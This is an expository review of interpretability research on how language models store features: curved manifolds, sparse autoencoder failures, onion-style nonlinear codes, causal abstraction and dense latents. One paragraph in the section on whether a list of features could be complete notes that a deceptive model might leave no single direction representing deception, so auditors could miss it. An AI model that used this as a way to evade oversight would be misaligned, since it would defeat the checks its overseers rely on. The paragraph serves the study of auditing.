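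The best number of active latents presumably depends on how many manifolds are active at once, so we can't assume that four is right for a language model. But the result suggests that an SAE can fail with either too few active latents or too many, and nobody knows the right number in advance.

Five kinds of SAE were trained at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 64, 128 or 256 active latents, and only those that explained over 85% of the variance were analysed. None achieved compact capture. For concepts such as days, colours and temperatures, adding more latents kept improving the reconstruction until the number of latents was much larger than the manifold's dimension. Most latents responded to a limited range of values, and these ranges overlapped, so these SAEs seem to show mainly dilution.

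The latents for years are an exception to this picture of local patches. Some were active on every tenth year, tracking the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. This resembles the factored codes of the previous section more than it resembles a poor approximation to a curve. If the model partly represents a year as a decade and a digit, the SAE's division may be correct.

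Researchers can sometimes reassemble a manifold afterwards by grouping latents. Engels and colleagues did this with latents that have similar directions, but Bhalla and colleagues found that this method worked poorly for days, colours and temperatures. They got better results by grouping latents that are often, or unusually rarely, active together. This also revealed a group that tracks how much error or imprecision a scientific text reports. Their comparison used only three latents per concept, and they consider the approach unreliable when a latent responds to several unrelated things.

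SAEs can still be a good place to start. In Claude, Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents that each covered a range of counts and together reproduced the curve closely. They noticed the curve because of the latents, after earlier attempts with probes and patching had made little progress. The geometric description was simpler than a list of interactions between dozens of latents, but it took researchers a lot of time to produce, and they could write it down only because they already knew which quantity to look for.

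### Common curves and rare features

A fragmented curve might do more harm if it takes latents away from other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of dividing up latents. Suppose feature i is active with probability pᵢ, and the SAE's loss on it is Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it has nᵢ latents. With N latents in total, the best division minimises

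Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), subject to Σ nᵢ = N.

An ordinary one-dimensional feature needs only one latent, but a curve can keep benefiting from more, because each one covers a shorter piece more accurately. For example, suppose that a curve is active on 10% of tokens and that one more latent reduces the loss on it by 0.001. The average loss then falls by 0.0001. Using that latent for a new feature that is active on one token in 100,000 would reduce the loss on that feature by at most 1, and the average loss by at most 0.00001. Refining the curve therefore reduces the SAE's average loss by at least ten times as much, and this advantage is larger for denser curves.

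Whether this matters at scale depends on two rates. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to 1/n^β. If β is larger than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N, the total number of latents. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would cover only five times as many features. In one of their simulations, a single very common curve took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

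Their experiments also gave a reason for optimism. SAEs trained on hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, kept improving slowly as they gained latents, with β at about 0.05 for spheres in six to eight dimensions. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, improvement stopped after about two latents per dimension. The SAEs had apparently learned one latent for each direction along each axis. The second case seems more realistic, because points on the circles that Engels and colleagues found also vary in their distance from the centre.

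Michaud and colleagues leave open which case applies to real SAEs, and their estimates of α don't settle the question. The activation frequencies of latents in Gemma Scope fall with a slope of −0.57 to −0.74 on a logarithmic plot, which they take to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the slope is −(1 + α), so α would be negative and the SAEs would be in the harmless case. Latent frequencies may also differ from feature frequencies, for instance because of absorption. More directly, they looked for nearly parallel latents in Gemma Scope, which should be common if many latents covered the same curve, and found few.

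### Autoencoders built from subspaces

Another response is to change the autoencoder so that its basic unit is a subspace. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) show why single directions tend to multiply. Suppose a feature fills part of a sphere in r dimensions, its length is t, and at most s latents may be active on it, with s below r. To rebuild every point to within an error ε, the number of latents must be at least a constant times

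(t/ε)^((r−s)/s).

With one active latent, halving the error doubles the number of latents needed for a two-dimensional feature and quadruples it for a three-dimensional one. If r latents can be active together, r latents are enough for an r-dimensional feature.

SAEs might still split the feature in that case. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, with the usual penalty on the sum of the latents' values, adding more directions to a complete set of axes lowers the loss. This happens for the same reason that the "red triangle" latent earlier had a lower penalty than separate latents for "red" and "triangle". The proof doesn't cover TopK autoencoders, which have no such penalty.

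Their alternative arranges decoder directions in groups and limits how many groups can be active, but lets the values within an active group vary freely. In Mistral 7B, they picked out 77 latents of an ordinary SAE that responded to month names, and the 12 most important made up 28% of the total activity. In the new design, they picked out eight groups, and the two most important made up 67%. The leading group contained the whole circle of months in calendar order. On GPT-2, the design also reduced absorption, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately than an ordinary SAE with the same budget.

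Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, applied the same principle to vision models. On artificial sums of manifolds, their autoencoders recovered individual manifolds with an R² of 0.93–0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a TopK SAE. They generated these data from the model that their method assumes, so the result shows that the method works when the assumption is true. In the vision model DINOv3, most of the concepts they found had two to four dimensions. They also re-examined the image classifier InceptionV1, which has a well-known set of neurons that each detect curved lines at a particular angle. They found that all of these neurons read from one continuous manifold.

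### The reply from the linear side

Defenders of the linear view can accept nearly all of this evidence, because a circle lies in a two-dimensional subspace. If θ is the angle for the current day, and f₁ = cos θ and f₂ = sin θ are treated as two features, the circle contributes f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ to the activation vector. This is the same linear equation as before, and a linear readout can recover both values. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense and object only to the claim that every feature is one-dimensional.

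The individual days are also easy to separate. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the dot product with Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and less for the other days. A threshold of 0.8 therefore picks out only Monday. Seven latents, one for each day, would describe the data without error, and they would be enough for a researcher who wants to know whether a text mentions Monday.

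This reply is weaker for finer quantities. With 150 counts on the same circle, the dot product between neighbouring counts is 0.999, so very little noise can make one look like the other. The probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained on Claude were typically off by about five characters. It makes little sense to describe the count as 150 separate features if the model can't reliably distinguish neighbouring counts.

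A third reply is that a model may not use the curve. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers. The model's number representations are curved, but the comparison depends mostly on a single direction for each number. An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second and adds it along a separate direction, so the pair becomes a point in a plane. A dozen neurons in two layers then determine which number is larger. Some respond only to particular ranges of values, and later ones combine these local comparisons. Moving the activations within this plane, which is two out of 3,584 dimensions, changed the model's answer predictably.

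The task may explain much of the difference from line-breaking. Deciding which of two numbers is larger requires only their order, which a straight line preserves. The numbers in these tests were also at least ten apart, so the model didn't need the resolution that a curve provides. Repeating the experiment with closer pairs, such as 57 and 58, would be interesting. Hindupur and colleagues also note that they showed these directions are sufficient to change the answer, but not that the model depends only on them.

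### Tangent spaces and a weaker linear hypothesis

In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise and a way to test it. Under their "weak linear representation hypothesis", an activation vector is a sum of ordinary feature directions scaled by their values and of points on curved manifolds. This is the additive mixture of manifolds with the rays listed separately. It differs from the weak hypothesis of Lee and colleagues, which is only that some features are linear.

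The test uses the tangent space, which is the set of directions in which an activation vector could move slightly and still be one the model produces. An ordinary feature can become a little stronger or weaker, so its contribution to the activation vector points along one of these directions. On a circle centred on the origin, the only possible movement is around the circle, at right angles to the vector. Projecting an activation vector onto its tangent space should therefore keep the linear terms and remove the circular ones. The remainder, called the normal part, should contain the curved terms.

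Mackey and colleagues tested this on a small network that had to reproduce a short list of sparse values and add numbers modulo 53, which such networks do using circles. When they kept only the tangent part, the network could still reproduce the list, but its addition accuracy fell to chance. With the normal part alone, it could still add but reproduced the list much less accurately.

They then applied the method to three language models, estimating the tangent space from how small changes to the input would alter later activations. They measured what each part contained with a linear readout that converts an activation vector into scores for possible output tokens. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the tangent part gave better results than the full vector on five of six sets of tests and matched it on the sixth. In OLMo-2 7B and LLaMA-3.2 3B, the tangent part also did better than the full vector on most of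 the language tests, but not on arithmetic. On arithmetic, the normal part did better than the full vector in OLMo, while in LLaMA either part alone did worse. This is roughly what one would expect if most concepts were linear and arithmetic relied partly on curves.

The method may understate the role of curves for two reasons. First, the readout is linear and detects single tokens, so it may favour information in a linear format. Second, the test works for a circle only if the radius is fixed. If a feature for the days of the week varies in strength as well as in angle, as Engels and colleagues found, its activations form a cone. Each activation vector then lies in the cone's tangent space at that point, so the test classifies it as linear even though the days still form a circle. Mackey and colleagues call their projection a heuristic and acknowledge that it may not capture every kind of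 manifold.

### Telling the two readings apart

Whether the unit is a curve or a set of separate points, the plots should show the same circles, but the two readings differ on how edits should generalise. If the unit is a curve, one operation should shift every value by the same amount. A researcher could fit a single linear map that adds five to character counts between 40 and 80, apply it to counts between 100 and 140, and check whether the line break moves by five characters. If the values are separate features that happen to lie on a curve, a map fitted to some of them need not work for the rest. If the task depends on only one direction, changing the other dimensions of the subspace should make no difference.

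None of these studies ran this test in full, but several came close. Each boundary head in Claude uses one fixed set of weights to align counts with widths from 40 to 150, which would be unlikely if the counts were unrelated features. In Llama, the circles that Feucht and colleagues fitted to ordinary addition also worked for months, days and hours. But for comparing numbers in Qwen, one straight direction per number seems enough, at least when the numbers are ten or more apart.

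## The view that some information is not stored linearly

Linear tools can find a circle, such as the one that represents the days of the week, so a curved shape is weak evidence for nonlinear storage. Information that no fixed linear readout can recover would be harder to reconcile with the sparse linear view.

### What a linear readout can miss

Suppose a network stores two properties of a text as a single number h along one direction. The sign of h gives the language, positive for French and negative for German. Its size gives the style, 1 for formal and 3 for informal. If the four combinations are equally common, h is −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability.

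A linear readout recovers the language from the sign of h, but it can't recover the style. The average of h is 0 for both formal and informal texts, so the best linear readout explains none of the variance in style. A single threshold on h classifies the style correctly in at most three cases out of four, for example by labelling every text with h below 2 as formal. A readout that squares h classifies every text correctly, because h² is 1 for formal texts and 9 for informal ones.

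A linear readout fails to recover the style because the vector's sign, which depends on the language, varies independently of the style. The vector's size alone doesn't cause the failure, since size along a direction is the feature's value in the ordinary linear picture. If every text were French, a linear readout would recover the style. This case also differs from nonlinear superposition, in which each feature adds its own direction and only the readout has to be nonlinear, because here the style only multiplies the language's contribution.

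Even so, an SAE could reconstruct h in this example with one latent for the positive direction and one for the negative. The sum of their values would be the size of h, which gives the style. But a researcher who looked only at which latents were active could identify the language but not the style.

### Tokens stored at different scales

The best-known example in a trained network comes from Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order. A GRU reads one token at a time and keeps all its memory in a single state vector. Gates control how much the next token can overwrite each entry in this vector. While repeating the sequence, the network receives each token it produces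 as its next input.

Csordás and colleagues use a toy model to explain how the smallest networks solve the task. Each token has the same direction at every position, and each position's contribution is 0.4 times as large as the one before. The sequence A, B, C produces A + 0.4B + 0.16C. A is the strongest direction, so the network outputs it first. The network then receives A as input and subtracts it, which leaves B as the strongest, and so on. They call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time. It works if each scale is less than half the previous one, because all the later tokens together are then weaker than the current one.

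No linear readout can tell which token is in second place. The table shows this for sequences of three tokens, each A or B.

| Sequence | AAA | AAB | ABA | ABB | BAA | BAB | BBA | BBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total scale of B | 0 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.4 | 1.56 |
| Is the second token B? | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The answer switches three times as the scale of B rises, so no single threshold on that scale works. The scale of A doesn't help, because the two scales always add up to 1.56. The code works like the digits of a number, where the second digit becomes the largest part only after one removes the first.

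Csordás and colleagues tested which networks use such a code by editing the state vector to try to change one or more stored tokens. They compared three hypotheses. The first is that each position has its own linear subspace, and the second is that each pair of neighbouring tokens has one. For both, they learned a rotation of the state vector, assigned the rotated coordinates to positions or pairs, and copied the relevant coordinates from another sequence. For the third, the onion hypothesis, they learned a vector for each token and a scale for each position, then added the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, multiplied by the position's scale. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

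| Width of the state vector | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Every network repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly, but neither linear hypothesis explains how the two smallest ones did it. At width 64, a linear probe decoded only 1% of sequences and a general nonlinear probe 4%, but a probe that removed one token at a time decoded 97%.

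The results in the onion column don't prove that a network stores positions by size, because the onion edit also succeeds 94% of the time at width 1,024, where the network has a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the learned scales can imitate the way the large networks close their gates one after another. The evidence that the small networks store positions by size also includes the failure of the linear edits and the behavior of their gates, which close gradually and all together as the sequence goes on.

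A shortage of dimensions doesn't fully explain the result either. When networks of width 64 had to repeat the sequence without receiving their own outputs, they learned a more linear code. A linear probe decoded 89% of sequences, and edits to pairs succeeded 95% of the time. The onion code seems to require both a narrow state and the feedback that makes peeling possible. Language models also receive their own outputs as input, so this feedback is available to them.

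### Has anyone found this in transformers?

Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers. A transformer rescales its activation vectors before each layer, which removes differences in overall length but preserves relative sizes. For example, 0.7a + 0.3b and 0.3a + 0.7b still point in different directions after rescaling, so a transformer could use the coefficients to record that a comes before b.

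*Order by Scale* reports a mechanism of this kind in a small attention-only transformer. The network recorded ordered relations through the relative sizes of the vectors in a weighted sum, rather than through the separate matrix for each role that Wattenberg and Viégas had suggested. With the illustrative weights above, a linear readout could detect *a* in first place, where its weight is 0.7. It could not detect *a* in second place, because its weight there, 0.3, lies between the weights for "first" and "absent". The experiment used a deliberately constrained task, and the paper leaves looking for the mechanism in language models to future work.

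The evidence from larger transformers is indirect. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) found that disturbing the direction of activations in Pythia models caused different damage from disturbing their magnitude. Repairing the attention pathways recovered 28.4% of the loss from directional damage, while repairing the normalisation step recovered 29.9% of the loss from changes in magnitude. Models with RMSNorm, a different kind of normalisation, showed another pattern. The magnitude of activations therefore matters to how some transformers compute, but this doesn't show that they store separate items at different magnitudes.

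*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) searched directly for a magnitude code and found evidence against one. Some attention heads attend to the start of the text by an amount that depends on the current position, so the size of their output would be a convenient way to encode that position. But the correlation between output size and position was weak, at most 0.31. The heads instead encoded position as a smooth curve along two fixed axes, a kind of shape that linear tools can find. So far nobody seems to have found an onion code in a language model.

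### Beliefs about a mean and a spread

Some quantities are easy to read linearly at any one value, but no single direction works for all values. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution, so its activations had to carry information about both the mean and the spread.

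When Sarfati and colleagues varied the mean from 300 to 700, the activations traced a smooth curve. Nine linear probes, one per mean, identified the right mean with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But the probe directions rotated gradually as the mean changed. A probe trained to separate a mean of 300 from 350 also worked on nearby pairs, but less well on more distant ones. The rotation was regular enough to predict the probe for 350 from the probes for 300 and 400.

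This affects steering. Sarfati and colleagues took the average activations for distributions with means of 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100, and moved activations halfway along the straight line between them. The model's predictions then centred on 500 but were much too spread out. Moving activations along the fitted curve instead shifted the mean and kept the spread close to 100. Steering with the rotating probes also preserved the spread, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

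The result is evidence about Llama's particular code, because a straight line need not have this effect. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-probability of a number x is

(μ/σ²)x − (1/(2σ²))x² + a constant.

A model could therefore represent all such distributions with two fixed directions in its last layer, one scaled by μ/σ² and the other by 1/σ². Ignoring the final rescaling, the midpoint between the representations of two distributions with the same spread and means of 300 and 700 would give a mean of exactly 500 and leave the spread unchanged. In Llama the spread widens, which suggests that it represents these distributions differently.

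Sarfati and colleagues also tried to predict the activations for any combination of mean and spread by adding the effect of changing the mean to the effect of changing the spread. The predictions did not match, which shows that mean and spread do not make separate additive contributions. The two-direction code would fail this test as well, because the effect of μ on μ/σ² depends on σ. Some other pair of quantities might still contribute additively, much as relabelling the Othello stones turned a poor linear fit into a good one, so the result does not rule out the additive mixture of manifolds that Bhalla and colleagues proposed.

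The main experiments use one small model, although several Llama, LFM and OLMo models have similar curves. These experiments also cover only numbers, and it is difficult to find a concept in ordinary text that varies as smoothly as a mean.

### Adding products of features to a dictionary

If additivity often fails, a dictionary might improve by including interactions between features. The word "surprise", for example, has one effect next to "birthday" and another next to "diagnosis". Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, added two components to an SAE and trained all three together on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. One component adds another weighted sum of the latents. The other adds a contribution from every pair of active latents, scaled by the product of their values. With 50,000 latents there are about 1.25 billion pairs, so the method gives each latent a list of 300 numbers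 and computes each pair's contribution from the two lists.

The extended SAE had 41.3% less reconstruction error than the SAE it was compared with. Replacing the real activations with its reconstructions also disturbed the model's predictions about 52% less. The linear component alone reduced this disturbance by 50.9%, and the products alone reduced it by 8.6%. Adding the products to the linear component improved the result by only about one percentage point.

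The large gain is therefore poor evidence for nonlinear storage. In Claflin's formula, the linear component is a weighted sum of the latents, which an ordinary SAE decoder can also compute. The linear component's advantage may come from differences in training or in which latents each component could use. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. The baseline SAE had an error of 0.275 and the extended SAE 0.162, but another SAE in the same paper reached 0.136, although the training conditions may not be comparable.

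The products have some independent support. Claflin found a learned interaction that responded to combinations of formality and emotion. Changing its strength affected the model's preference for formal and emotional words in a way that was not the sum of two separate effects (p = 0.027). But this interaction was the most sensitive of 7,500 candidates, and the texts that activated such interactions most strongly were uninformative, often just the word "that" or a closing bracket. Including the interactions would describe the activations slightly more accurately, but the components would be harder to understand.

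### Could a list of features ever be complete?

The examples so far concern how a network stores a value. A broader objection is that a network may use information without storing it as a value at all. Csordás and colleagues credit Lewis Smith with the distinction between the weak and strong linear hypotheses. Smith criticizes the strong version when it is combined with a second claim, that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand. Together, these claims form the strong feature hypothesis, which implies that a long enough list of features would describe the whole network.

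Smith accepts that many features are linear but gives several reasons to doubt that all of them are. Concepts have no obvious smallest unit, since "dog" could be one feature or a combination of breeds. Some variables may only make sense as part of a calculation, like a counter that tracks how many times a program has repeated a step. Such a counter could have a linear direction and still be impossible to interpret from the texts that activate it alone. The meaning of a direction may also depend on which other parts of the network use it.

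The most far-reaching argument, which borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can behave as though it follows a rule without containing a statement of the rule. Smith's example is a chess program that prefers one move because a search through many possible continuations favoured it. The program's final choice must appear somewhere, but the reason may not be recorded in any single place. Similarly, a bacterium acts in ways that promote its reproduction without representing reproduction as a goal. If a language model were deceptive in this way, an auditor could search every direction without finding one that represents deception.

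This argument establishes only a possibility. Its chess example is not a close match for one pass through a language model, because the search runs the network many times. The argument doesn't depend on nonlinear storage, so evidence for more linear features doesn't refute it. Its main implication is that an auditor who finds nothing worrying has less reason to be reassured. Auditors still have reason to look for features, because they can find a worrying representation without a complete list.

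### When a nonlinear map can fit anything

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why simply allowing nonlinear explanations would not be enough. The paper studies causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Researchers find a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's intermediate variables. They then replace one variable's value on one input with its value on another, convert the result back into activations, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

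The map is usually a rotation, which amounts to assuming that each variable has a linear subspace. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task. The proof assumes that

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can,
- different inputs always produce different activations at every layer,
- some activation vector at each layer can produce any given output,
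- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps, and
- the network solves the task.

The second assumption, that every input has its own activation vector, matters most because it lets a sufficiently complicated map act as a lookup table. The map can identify the input, attach whatever intermediate values the algorithm would have computed, and convert any swapped combination of those values back into activations that give the required output. The fit is perfect, but it is not evidence of how the network reached its answer.

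Their experiments show that training can find such maps. They used the same kind of name-completion prompt as the earlier Mary and John example. The algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear and then picks one. With a nonlinear map, it fitted Pythia models of all four sizes perfectly, even when their weights were random. It could also fit the trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer nonlinear map fitted it almost perfectly throughout training. The accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

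The last result favours linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues caution that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. A linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the map too may have learned part of the task. A linear readout can still find information that the network doesn't use, as with the ANDs that are readable from random layers.

### Restrictions that nonlinear explanations need

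Nonlinear explanations can still be right under the theorem, but a good fit is evidence for one only if something prevents the map from memorising. One safeguard is to test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map's accuracy fell sharply because it had learned the names rather than a general way to read their order.

The onion representation meets this standard fairly well. The intervention uses one vector per token and a simple formula for the scales, with the same four parameters per coordinate at every position, so it can't treat each sequence separately. When Csordás and colleagues removed the exponential change in scale and fixed part of the formula, the intervention's accuracy at width 64 fell from 87% to 21%. A stricter test would fit the scales on the first six positions and try to change tokens in the last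 three. If the intervention still worked in small networks but failed in large ones, that result would also settle the doubt raised by its success at width 1,024.

The rotating probes in Llama pass a similar test, because Sarfati and colleagues could predict the probe for a mean they had left out. Claflin's products have not been tested this way. A useful test would be to train the dictionary on data where certain pairs of latents are never active together, then check whether the products predict what happens when they are. The same test should be run on an ordinary dictionary with the same number of parameters, since it might do just as well by giving common pairs their own latents.

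## Whether directions that are active most of the time are real features

Although training is meant to keep latents sparse, SAEs for language models usually contain some that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Researchers disagree about whether these dense latents are training failures that a better SAE would not have, or whether they correctly capture information the model needs on every token, such as how far it is into a sentence. The answer matters because some SAE developers add a training penalty to get rid of dense latents.

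### The densest latents in GPT-2

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, examined the densest latents of various SAEs for one layer of GPT-2. The same few kept turning up, even in SAEs with different numbers of latents:

- a latent active on about 40% of tokens, which grew stronger later in the text
- a latent active on about 35% of tokens, which was stronger earlier in the text (leaving out the first token)
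- a latent active on about 30% of tokens, which was far stronger on the first token than anywhere else
- a latent active on about 20% of tokens, which was strongest on repetitive text such as series of dates or records of chess games

A random failure of training would probably differ from one SAE to the next, so this recurrence is some evidence of a real signal. But the first-token latent shows how a rare feature can look dense. The texts were 64 tokens long, so first tokens made up only 1.6% of the data. The latent also activated on other tokens, but most of those activations were small and had no apparent meaning. Gao and colleagues conjecture that they are interference from other directions.

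The first-token and repetition latents each had a partner that pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction and was active less often. Gao and colleagues could not interpret the partners, and conjectured that the pairs are a symptom of failed optimisation, in which the partner cancels mistaken activations of the first latent.

An SAE's settings can also produce dense latents. When Gao and colleagues allowed 512 latents to be active at once on GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations, the SAEs learned something closer to principal components, with many dense latents that were noticeably harder to interpret.

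### Removing the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found the subspace spanned by its dense latents, removed that subspace from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. If training produced dense latents whatever the data, the new SAE should have had about as many as before. It had far fewer, or "virtually no" dense latents in the words of the paper's introduction. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse latents did not have this effect. The results were similar for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

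Longer training did not remove dense latents either. Their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps and then stayed the same.

This is good evidence that dense latents depend on a particular part of the activation space, but it doesn't show what that part contains. That part could hold many moderately common features that the SAE has combined, and removing them would also remove the dense latents. Sun and colleagues accept that some dense latents may be such noisy mixtures. The control also matched the number of latents rather than the variance removed, and dense latents may account for more variance than sparse ones.

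The dense subspace is also less likely to be an accident of one training run, because separately trained SAEs for different layers of Gemma had dense latents that spanned similar subspaces across layers 10 to 22. Subspaces spanned by randomly chosen sparse latents had almost nothing in common from layer to layer.

### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

Sun and colleagues found opposite pairs of latents in GPT-2 and Gemma, and in two SAE designs. They compared each latent with every other latent, multiplied the cosine similarity of the two encoder directions by that of the two decoder directions, and took the largest product as the latent's score. A perfectly opposite pair scores (−1) × (−1) = 1. Most latents that were active on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Two nearly identical latents would score just as high, but Sun and colleagues found no such duplicates.

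Because latents can't be negative, an SAE needs two of them, ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*), to represent a quantity *x* that can take either sign. This can explain opposite pairs without assuming that optimisation failed. If *x* is positive as often as it is negative, each latent is active on at most half of the tokens, even though *x* has a value on every token. This may be why densities of up to 50% are common.

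The two latents in a pair should be active at the same time if one cancels the other's mistakes, but at different times if they are the two ends of one line. In the pairs that Sun and colleagues examined most closely, the active latent often switched when the topic of the text changed, which fits the second explanation. The partners in GPT-2 that Gao and colleagues could not interpret may still be a different case.

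### What the dense latents track

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using an automatic test for each.

| Class | What the latents track | Test for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context binding | Which of two ideas in the current text is active | Over 75% of the changes caused by steering go the intended way |
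| Output entropy | How spread out the model's predictions are | Over 20% of the encoder direction lies where it barely affects the scores for the next token |
| Initial letter | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, share a first letter |
| Part of speech | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Word class predicts when the latent is active (AUC above 0.75) |
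| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction |

The position latents are the easiest to accept as real features. A model can't predict a full stop well without some idea of how long the sentence has run, so it makes sense to keep this information available on every token. One paragraph-tracking latent did not respond to line breaks that Sun and colleagues inserted in the middle of paragraphs, so it seems to track real paragraphs rather than formatting.

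The initial-letter latents show that the boundary between dense and sparse is somewhat arbitrary. Of the 114 latents that passed the test at layer 25, only 21 were active on more than 10% of tokens. A latent for tokens starting with R was active on 16% of tokens, while one for tokens starting with "br" was active on 0.6%. They seem to have the same kind of function at different levels of detail.

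The evidence for the part-of-speech class is weaker. Narrower categories such as "verb" predicted the latents poorly, so Sun and colleagues combined several categories into "meaningful words". This raised the AUC to about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers, but they chose the combined category partly because it fitted the latents.

In Gemma, one opposite pair of dense latents covered most of the first principal component and had no obvious meaning. The other dense latents overlapped little with the top five components, so they were not simply rebuilding the directions of greatest variance, even though that is the quickest way to lower the reconstruction error. A direction with high variance may also have little effect on the model. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that devoted 593 latents to the direction of greatest variance, although changing that direction after the first token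 had no functional effect. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output used only two latents for it.

Altogether, the six classes cover less than half of the dense latents, which leaves plenty of room for training failures among the rest.

### A direction that regulates confidence

The entropy latents are unusual because they affect predictions without favouring any particular token. The output head, which scores the possible next tokens in the model's last step, is almost insensitive to some directions, yet activation vectors often have large components along them. In Gemma, 75% of the latents aligned with these directions were dense, and those dense latents made up 40% of all dense latents at layer 25.

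A component that the last step ignores can still matter because the model rescales the activation vector before that step. Suppose the part that affects the scores has length 3 and the ignored part has length 4. The whole vector has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the useful part to 0.6. Without the ignored part, the useful part would have length 1, and all the differences between scores would be two thirds larger. If only two tokens were possible and their scores differed by 1.2, removing the ignored part would raise the difference to 2 and the probability of the likelier token from 77% to 88%. Increasing the ignored part therefore makes the model less confident by spreading the probabilities more evenly, which raises their entropy.

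Sun and colleagues tested this by removing the direction of one opposite pair. This lowered the entropy of the predictions much more than removing randomly chosen latents did. They then repeated the test with the rescaling factor frozen at its original value. If the explanation above is right, removing the direction should now have little effect, and the change in entropy was indeed much smaller. The pair's activity was also strongly correlated with entropy in ordinary text.

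This is the best evidence that a dense latent can correspond to something the model uses. It combines a correlation, an intervention, and a second intervention that blocks the proposed mechanism. But it applies to only one pair. Removing some of the other latents in this class had a negligible effect, and Sun and colleagues suggest these may have a different role.

### Directions whose meaning depends on the text

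The context-binding latents, found mostly in the middle layers, stay active over long stretches of text. In an article about a casino, one latent of a pair was active on facts about the casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another article, one of the same two latents was active on healthcare and the other on a press conference.

Sun and colleagues tested whether these directions affect what the model writes. They gave the model a text of at least 400 tokens and had it continue the text once normally and once steered towards each latent of the pair. To steer it, they removed the pair's directions from the activations and then added one latent's direction at twice the strength it had shown in that text. Another language model compared each continuation with passages that had activated each latent and judged which latent's passages it resembled more, or answered that it was unclear.

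When steering changed the verdict, it usually did so in the intended direction (in 76.5% and 81.5% of cases for two of the pairs). For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, only 2% to 5% of the judgements were unclear when the judge saw passages from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when the passages came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that the directions work like registers, which hold whichever idea is currently active instead of one fixed concept. They would resemble the arbitrary labels that a model could use to bind objects to their properties.

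The contrast between the two kinds of passages is weaker evidence than it looks, because a continuation about a casino will rarely resemble passages about healthcare, even if the latent has an abstract meaning that applies to both. A natural control would be to repeat the test on sparse latents with a known fixed meaning. If the judge could easily match those latents' continuations to passages from other texts, the register explanation would be more convincing. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a general feature that is hard to put into words.

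If they are right, a list that gives each latent one description would be misleading here, even though the information lies along a linear direction. An auditor would have to work out what the direction represents in each text.

### Why sparsity can't find the right axes for dense features

A subspace can be real even if the individual latents in it are not. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and are each active independently with probability p. An SAE with latents along these directions has 2p active latents on average. If its latents are rotated by 45°, both are usually active whenever either feature is, so the average is about 2(2p − p²), counting each opposite pair as one latent. For p = 0.01, the rotated version has almost twice as many active latents, so training strongly favors the correct directions. For p = 1, both versions have two active latents and reconstruct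 the activations equally well, so sparsity can't be used to identify the correct directions.

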